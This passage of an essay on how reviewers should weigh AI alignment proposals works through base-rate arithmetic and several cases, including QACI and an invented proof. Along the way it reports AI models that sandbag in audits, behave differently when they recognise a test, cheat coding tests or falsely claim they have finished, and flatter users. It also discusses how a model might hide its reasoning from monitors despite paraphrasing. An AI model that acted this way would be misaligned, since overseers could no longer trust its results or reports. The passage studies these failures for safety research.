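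Five models are too few to measure a success rate. Someone tossing a coin for each would get at most one right about 19% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the auditors were worse than chance. Still, it shows that a capable team can work for weeks and be badly wrong in both directions. Their methods had mostly worked shortly before, in a practice round with simpler models, but that success didn't carry over.

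People trying to beat the auditors made the sandbagging models. A model that began to sandbag by accident might be easier to catch, especially if it reasoned openly about what it was doing. A failure to catch the deliberately made sandbaggers is therefore strong evidence against relying on these methods when somebody may have tampered with a model, but weaker evidence about accidental sandbagging.

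The auditors found that training a sandbagging model on one correct answer to a test question restored its full performance every time. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was an unreliable way to identify sandbaggers. But a developer who only wants to know what a model can do could apply it to every model without working out which ones are sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that their artificial sandbaggers may respond to this training more readily than real ones would.

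They also tried several more techniques after learning the answers, and some looked promising. They don't count this as strong evidence that the auditors could have won. Anyone judging a new auditing proposal should also ask whether the people running its successful tests already knew what they were looking for.

### Why a pass may not carry over

An AI can behave differently when it recognises a test, unlike Newman's motor, whose efficiency did not depend on whether it was being measured. OpenAI's o3 changed its behaviour a great deal depending on what it believed its grader wanted. A more capable model will probably be better at recognising tests, so the same good result from it may be weaker evidence that an alignment proposal works.

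The flaws that researchers practise on today are also fairly crude. Bowkis and colleagues cite results on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Current models often reveal their intentions in their written reasoning. A method that catches this misbehaviour may miss it in a model that plans better and writes down less of its reasoning.

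Most sciences recover from such mistakes by trying again. Bowkis and colleagues mention the luminiferous aether, which nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Physicists eventually gave it up because of experiments and a better theory, and the mistake hurt nobody. If a mistaken safety test leads a company to release a dangerous AI, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. This is the same worry as Yudkowsky's "first critical try".

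A method's failure on one model is better evidence of how it would do on a more capable model than a pass is. If a method can't find a flaw that researchers planted in a 70-billion-parameter model, there is little reason to trust it with a much more capable one. The main exception is a method that failed because the AI applying it did so badly, since a better investigator might use it well.

### AI systems as judges

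Having an AI judge proposals could save expert time, the scarcest resource in reviewing them, but AI systems judge some ideas too harshly and others too generously. Some chatbots, for example, encourage users who wrongly believe they have made a breakthrough.

Approval from an AI judge that flatters people can be weak evidence that a proposal is sound, even if the judge approves nearly all sound proposals. If it approved 95% of sound proposals and 80% of unsound ones, its approval would raise a proposal's chance of being sound from the earlier base rate of 0.5% to only about 0.6%.

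Models can also be too dismissive. Shortly after Alpöge's announcement, Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found one and that the problem was still open. In *One Tiny Map*, Aragon describes telling an AI about the discovery, which it politely refused to believe because people constantly claim to have settled famous problems. That is a good reason for doubt before looking, but not for rejecting a map that takes minutes to check.

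AuditBench provides more systematic evidence, though its AI investigator judged models, not proposals. One model became steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for flattery even though it had summaries that described the behaviour directly. When the investigator used a tool meant to make models more honest, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and it wasted time following these up. It was often better at collecting evidence than at interpreting it, and interpretation is the skill a judge of alignment proposals needs most.

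Using several AI judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Bowkis and colleagues point out that copies of a model share training and therefore tend to make the same mistakes. If the same model helped write the proposal, it may overlook its own error. They add that training on human approval concentrates a model's errors where human reviewers are least likely to notice them, so adding a human reviewer may not fix the problem either.

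An AI judge is more useful when it has to find a specific flaw than when it gives a verdict, because a person can check a claimed flaw but not a bare approval. At the error rate that the audit of AI peer reviewers found in machine learning, a human would have to check about three mathematical complaints to find a real one. Finding a real flaw is worth that effort, provided that nobody rejects a proposal before the complaints are checked.

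Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to test how far people and AI systems can trust such judgments. Researchers could take questions that only specialists can answer reliably and see whether an AI helps non-specialists answer them correctly. They could also use research finished after the AI's training ended, since the answer is known but the AI can't have memorised it.

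## Deciding whether to dismiss a proposal

No existing test can certify a whole alignment proposal, so a reviewer has to decide on weaker evidence. The older filters suggest doing it in this order:

1. Decide whether the question is reading the proposal, endorsing it or relying on it.
2. Ask whether the proposal contradicts an established result, and check that it meets the result's assumptions.
3. Look for signs of unsound content before signs of unsound form.
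4. Search for a specific break.
5. When dismissing the proposal, state the objection and what would answer it.

A reviewer can skip to the last step as soon as the decision is clear.

### How well the precedents support each step

There is a strong case for reviewers to say what kind of decision they are making when they dismiss a proposal, because each of the older filters has a good record at only one kind. Few reviewers do this. SocArXiv, an online archive of social science papers, did it well. For about three months from November 2025, it turned away new papers that proposed AI models, tested them or theorised about AI's future, though it still considered some empirical research on AI in society. Cohen (2026), the archive's director, explained that it wanted to ease the pressure on its moderators and gain time to write a policy, which made clear that the pause was not a verdict on the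 papers. A reviewer who has no time for an alignment proposal can say so just as plainly.

Patent law strongly supports the second step, but the step will rarely settle whether to dismiss a proposal, because few newcomers propose anything that known theorems rule out. A reviewer who cites a theorem should also say which of its assumptions the proposal meets. Such objections usually fail because the proposal does not meet all of them.

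The support for putting content before form is only moderate, because nobody has measured how well the physicists' and mathematicians' signs work. But form is clearly getting less informative. The moderators of the EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, describe posts that look worth reading but contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas. Since July 2026 the forum has labelled posts by how much of the text a detection program attributes to AI. Signs of form can justify little more than a label like this, which authors can dispute and which leaves readers to decide whether to read on.

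Cryptography is the precedent for trying to break a proposal. It strongly supports declining to rely on an untested proposal and rejecting one that somebody has actually broken. That support is weaker in alignment, where most supposed breaks are only arguments, though a specific story of how a proposal fails, such as the breaker's stolen diamond, can still defeat a claimed guarantee.

Landau's printed cards and the patent examiner's written reasons both support the last step, which may be the most useful thing alignment researchers could borrow. A stated objection lets the author correct the reviewer, and it needn't take long to write. In July 2026 a mathematician received a 12-page counterexample that an AI had written. He replied that he wasn't reading informal mathematics by AI and asked for the whole thing in Lean, so the sender knew exactly what to do next. Four hours later the sender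 told him that another AI had translated it.

### An AI that follows the golden rule

The 2022 LessWrong post *We Need a Consolidated List of Bad AI Alignment Solutions* asks for bad alignment ideas and offers one, in which the AI would treat humans as it would want a more powerful agent to treat it. The AI might still have a strange goal, such as turning the universe into paperclips. But it would know that humans want things, and that a more powerful agent might want something other than paperclips. It would hope that such an agent would leave it alone and perhaps share some resources, so it would mostly stay out of humanity's way while it converted everything else, and might pass on some technology.

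The proposer thought the rule would also protect itself, because an AI that wouldn't want a stronger agent to remove its golden rule would have a reason not to remove its own. The inspiration was superrationality, the idea that agents who reason alike should expect each other to make the same choice and should therefore cooperate.

The best objection was that the proposal did not address value loading, the problem of getting a system to have the values its makers intend. The proposer had described a rule but no training that would make an AI follow it.

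The proposer's own objection is that the AI would have to think like a mind smarter than itself. This is weaker than it looks, because the AI only has to work out what it would want from a stronger agent, which it could presumably do. A child can want adults to be kind without being able to predict what they will think. The proposer also considered leaving out the stronger agent's thoughts, but concluded that this amounted to Kant's ethics and left the original problem of putting ethics into a machine, known as value loading, which is the main difficulty.

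The proposal also breaks if we assume the AI obeys the rule perfectly. A paperclip maximiser would want a stronger agent to give it more paperclips. If it follows the rule literally, it will give humans paperclips, and it may not even object to a stronger agent melting it down to make them. Suppose instead that the rule means "serve the weaker agent's wishes, whatever they are". The AI would like a stronger agent to devote the whole universe to its wishes, so it should devote the whole universe to ours. Neither reading gives the result the proposer expected, in which humans keep the Earth and the AI takes the rest.

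Now for the arithmetic. Suppose a filter rejects any proposal that doesn't explain how the AI would acquire its values. In the notation used earlier, the chance that a rejected proposal is sound after all is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

If "sound" means a complete solution, the share of proposals that are sound (p) might be 0.1%. A complete solution would almost have to explain value loading, so the share of sound proposals that pass the filter (s) might be 90%, and the share of unsound ones that pass (f) might be 20%. A rejected proposal then has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being sound. If "sound" means containing an idea that somebody could use, p might be 5% and s only 50%, which raises the chance to about 3%. Ten minutes' careful thought is then worthwhile if a usable idea is worth more than about five hours of the reviewer's time. If p is 1%, the idea has to be worth more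 than about 27 hours.

So nobody should endorse the golden rule as a solution under any of these guesses, but a reader who values usable ideas has a decent reason to think about it for ten minutes. A careful reviewer might write:

> Your rule specifies how the AI should treat people but not how to train it to follow the rule, so I don't think this is a solution yet. Even an AI that followed it might give us paperclips, because that is what it would want for itself. Can you restate the rule so that it protects people whose wishes are nothing like the AI's?

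### QACI

Some proposals take much longer to judge. QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", is an attempt to give a superintelligent AI a goal written entirely in mathematics. Tamsin Leake devised it, and it became the main research agenda of Orthogonal, a European nonprofit.

Suppose a user named Cindy has her computer generate a gigabyte of random data, called the question. The data is so long and random that it should identify a single place and time in the world. Cindy then spends a while writing a file, called the answer. The AI has to work out what she would have written if the question had been something else, such as a request to specify the AI's utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score. The AI's goal is to maximise the function she would have chosen.

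The imaginary Cindy doesn't have to solve ethics in one sitting. Her answer can be a formula that refers to another imaginary Cindy, who receives her notes and continues the work, and so on for as many rounds as she likes. One attraction of the plan is that the AI can't manipulate the real Cindy's answers, because her session is already over, whereas an AI trained on human approval may learn to manipulate the people who give it.

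Readers pointed out that, after millions of rounds, an imaginary Cindy might be hit by a truck on a walk, or drop a cup on the keyboard and send the AI gibberish as its instructions. Leake suggested asking a thousand Cindys slightly different questions and discarding garbled answers. Another reader asked why the AI would be careful while gathering information and computing power, which it has to do before it knows its goal. Leake hoped it would guess that Cindy would dislike a lot of damage, whatever she wanted, but this didn't reassure the reader.

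The largest gap is that nobody knew how to build an AI that reliably pursues a formal goal. Orthogonal treats building such an AI as a separate half of its plan, so this is a valid objection to the plan but not to the goal itself. Leake and Persson later wrote the goal out as mathematics in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, which gave critics something much more definite to criticize.

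### "Heuristics That Almost Always Work"

One reader of the QACI proposal had "a pretty strong heuristic" that clever schemes like it are doomed, and thought the proposal lacked security mindset. Another called this a "Heuristic That Almost Always Works", and the one most likely to ruin the field's chances. The second reader agreed that almost all clever schemes fail, but argued that security mindset means looking for flaws, and that people who never ask how each scheme fails are guaranteed to miss any that works.

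Someone replied that looking for flaws is only ordinary paranoia, whereas security mindset means having a really good reason to believe there are none. The distinction comes from Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), which defines ordinary paranoia as the habit of imagining attacks and blocking each one. An explanation of *security mindset* on LessWrong adds that a designer could keep finding and patching flaws forever without reaching a secure design. Schneier's client, with his four versions of a bad cipher, had this problem.

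"Heuristics That Almost Always Work", an essay by Scott Alexander, begins with a security guard in a pillow shop that burglars almost never visit. The noises he hears are always the wind, so he stops getting up to check. He is now right 99.9% of the time, and the shop could replace him with a rock that has "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it. In another story, a queen hires experts to watch a volcano. Some secretly rely on a rock with a message that the volcano isn't erupting, and they have a better record than the honest experts, who sometimes raise false alarms. By the time the volcano erupts, five hundred years later, only the rock's followers are left.

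Alexander worries mainly about false confidence. Someone who starts out 99.9% sure that nothing will happen may ask several experts, hear them all agree, and become 99.999% sure. But if the experts all just assumed that nothing ever happens, without examining the case, their agreement is no reason to be more confident.

The filter formula gives the same result. A rule that rejects every clever scheme has s and f both equal to zero, so rejection doesn't change the probability that a scheme is sound. Actually searching for a flaw does better. Suppose the search wrongly rejects 5% of sound schemes and finds a flaw in half of the unsound ones. In this table, a scheme is sound if an AI pursuing its formal goal would lead to a good future, and the base rates are guesses.

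| Base rate | After the rock rejects it | After a search finds an apparent break | After a search finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.19% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.5% | 9.1% |

Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Alexander, *Rock is Strong*, defends some of the rocks. A rock with "your perpetual motion machine does not work" written on it is always right. But Mowshowitz doubts that a rock about contrarian ideas could be right 99.9% of the time. A columnist who debunked two such ideas a week would need about ten years to reach a thousand columns, and could make only one mistake. Plenty of true ideas sound ridiculous at first, so the rock's accuracy depends on which ideas its owner counts as ridiculous. "Clever schemes" is a similarly loose category. When QACI was criticized for its moving parts, Leake replied that it didn't seem especially complex compared with other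 plans for saving the world.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much harm a mistake does. A former lifeguard who commented on Mowshowitz's reply used to check the pool every 15 to 30 seconds, and guessed that somebody was drowning on about one check in 100,000. A rock with "nobody is drowning" written on it would be right 99.999% of the time but would miss every drowning.

The two sides in the QACI dispute were mostly answering different questions. It is sensible to require good reason to think a plan has no flaws before using it to switch on a superintelligence. But if people required this before reading a proposal, they would never read any, including one that would eventually meet the requirement. The sceptic partly accepted this point and expressed respect for Leake's brainstorming, and had also made the concrete objection that nobody could build the AI.

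Whether to read the mathematics depends on the base rate. Suppose it takes 20 hours. With a base rate of 5%, reviewers would spend about 400 hours for each sound goal they read, which is cheap for something so valuable. At 0.1% it would be 20,000 hours, or more than ten working years, and a reviewer could reasonably ask for a shorter version first. None of the figures in the table comes close to justifying reliance. A reviewer who leans towards the higher base rate might write:

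> I wouldn't rely on QACI, because it needs an AI that faithfully pursues a formal goal and nobody knows how to make one. That isn't an objection to the goal itself, so I'd like to read the formal version. Could you first explain what stops the AI from doing harm while its guesses about Cindy's answer are still poor?

Another critic discussed the proposal with Leake at length and was mostly convinced that it was workable, but still worried that the AI might do nothing forever because it could never be sure which actions Cindy would want. Whether or not it is right, this objection is far more useful than the one about clever schemes.

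### Hebbar's exercise

The alignment researcher Vivek Hebbar has set critics an exercise that requires this kind of detail. The critic picks a proposal and a task for the AI, and describes the training as concretely as possible. The critic then takes two or three arguments from *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list for MIRI, and explains what each means for this proposal, whether it is valid, and exactly what would go wrong. Hebbar also asks for loopholes in the argument, and for the broadest class of proposals that the critic's objections rule out.

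One alignment researcher criticized a plan to have an AI reason in plain English while people checked its reasoning for deceptive schemes. Yudkowsky argues that training an AI to have acceptable-looking thoughts also trains it to hide the others. The plan's defence was a second program that would reword the AI's reasoning to scramble any code hidden in the choice of words. The researcher replied that the AI could learn to hide its thoughts in whatever meaning survives the rewording. This is a specific way the plan could fail, and somebody could test it by training a small model under those conditions.

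The rest of the answer is less convincing. Yudkowsky also argues that an AI's abilities carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. The critic accepted this because nothing in the plan ensured the opposite, and had only a "shaky intuition" that the argument might fail when the real task closely resembles the training. The critic described the broadest class ruled out as every proposal without explicit reasons to expect exactly an aligned AI. This included every specific proposal for training a general AI that the critic knew of.

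That is a reason not to rely on any of those proposals, since their proponents haven't made their case, but it doesn't show that the proposals would fail. The critic acknowledged that the answer was mostly a dump of intuitions.

Hebbar's exercise requires a harder search for a break than the procedure above, and it includes a question about loopholes that critics rarely ask themselves. It also counts a proposal as promising if it fails as written but looks fixable, a rule that could have helped Heegner's readers. Its weakness is that the critic doesn't have to say what the verdict is for. A critic could treat the same verdict as a reason to keep a plan out of a laboratory or as a reason to stop reading about it, but it would justify only the first.

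### An invented proof of alignment

In an invented case, a retired teacher named Orla sends a reviewer "The Recursive Coherence Theorem", a 60-page paper she wrote with a chatbot. The first two pages are about the paper's importance for humanity. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* warns that such an opening makes readers less likely to take a paper seriously, but the opening doesn't make the theorem false. Orla also attached a Lean file, which compiles without errors.

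The reviewer has to search for her argument, but it is short. An AI is aligned if it "resonates" with human values. By Assumption 7, a recursively coherent AI resonates with any set of values that it can describe accurately. A good language model can describe human values accurately, so if it is recursively coherent, it is aligned.

The conclusion does follow, as the computer showed. But a good language model can also describe a swindler's values accurately, so by the same argument it resonates with swindlers. Either Assumption 7 is false or "resonating" with values has nothing to do with acting on them. This is Aaronson's test for arguments that prove too much, and it takes about five minutes.

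Mathematicians have quick checks for a file like Orla's. Rute (2025) describes a colleague who wanted a separate file for each open problem, so that anyone could paste a claimed solution into an online editor and see whether it compiles, whether the author has changed the theorem, and what the proof assumes. Rute suspected that this would mainly help with cranks, since other people can usually get Lean working themselves. In alignment, it would be impossible to check whether the author has changed the theorem, because nobody has written an agreed formal statement of what it means for an AI to be aligned. Orla had to write her own statement, and the mistake in her proof is there.

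In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu separate three questions about machine-checked results: whether the proof is genuine, whether the formal statement means what its author says in words, and whether the problem has any content. Orla's proof is genuine, but its formal statement doesn't match Orla's description of it. A theorem about AIs that are both perfectly obedient and perfectly disobedient would be true only because no such AI exists, so the problem would have no content.

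A file that compiles doesn't always settle even the first question. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean accepted. The proof exploited a function that extracts part of a text. Given a request for one byte at an enormous position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty result, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Anything can be proved from that contradiction. The bug was outside the kernel, the small core of Lean that checks proofs, so it is a reason to look at how a proof was run rather than to distrust Lean in general.

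Even if Orla's file had almost compiled, it would not have been a partial success. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that programmers can often fix a program by slightly changing what it does, but they can't change the theorem to repair a proof. A few remaining errors may therefore mean that the theorem is false.

Orla's paper shows how much the reason for a rejection matters. The table keeps the 0.5% base rate from the first example, and the other figures are guesses.

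| Reason for rejecting | s | f | Chance that the rejected paper is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote it, and 5% of sound papers are AI-written | 95% | 40% | 0.04% |
| An AI wrote it, and half of sound papers are AI-written | 50% | 40% | 0.42% |
| A key assumption proves too much | 99% | 20% | 0.006% |

As more good researchers write with AI, rejecting a paper for that reason becomes almost useless. In the second row it lowers the chance that the paper is sound only from 0.5% to 0.42%. With a base rate of 5%, the second row rises to about 4% and the third only to 0.07%, so the verdict based on Assumption 7 hardly depends on the guess. A careful reviewer might write:

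> I stopped reading at Assumption 7, which implies that an AI that can describe a swindler's values also shares them. If you can prove that assumption, or restate it so that it covers human values but not a swindler's, please send me just that page.

### How a dismissal goes wrong

A reviewer can dismiss a proposal that the author didn't make. The easiest sign to spot is that the author could accept the whole objection without changing anything. For example, a reviewer makes this mistake with QACI by offering "Nobody can build an AI that pursues a formal goal" as an objection to the goal itself. Reviewers can avoid the mistake by first restating the proposal in a sentence or two and asking the author whether that is right. Even careful critics need to check. One alignment researcher who wrote imaginary dialogues with colleagues about their plans warned that he was probably presenting stupider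 versions of some of the plans.

An objection can also be too strong, so that it would reject work the reviewer accepts. The reviewer can check by applying the same objection to a favourite project. "This has too many moving parts" would rule out most research programmes in the field. So would "you haven't shown that this works on an AI smarter than us", because nobody has shown that for any proposal. If the objection still seems fair, it is probably an argument against relying on either the favourite project or the newcomer's proposal. A reviewer who wants to fund one and ignore the other has to find some further difference between them.

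Other dismissals cite a consensus that doesn't exist. Phrases like "everyone knows this doesn't work" are a warning sign, especially if the reviewer can't say who showed it or where. In March 2022 a bingo card of bad opinions about AI alignment circulated online. Somebody posted a new version with an answer to each square, complaining that such cards never explain what is wrong with the arguments they mock. The answers let readers check whether the experts had a reason or only a shared dislike. It also matters how many of the people who rejected a proposal had read it. By the earlier calculation, a rejection based on the rule about clever schemes provides no evidence, so five of them provide none either.

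Reviewers find it hard to see these mistakes in their own work, but a test could reveal them. Mowshowitz suggests that the queen should occasionally dump something strange-smelling beside the volcano and see which of her experts report it. The moderators of an alignment forum could similarly take old proposals that turned out to be useful but that few people remember, rewrite them in a newcomer's style, and slip them into the queue. If reviewers passed 12 out of 20, that would give a rough first estimate of s.
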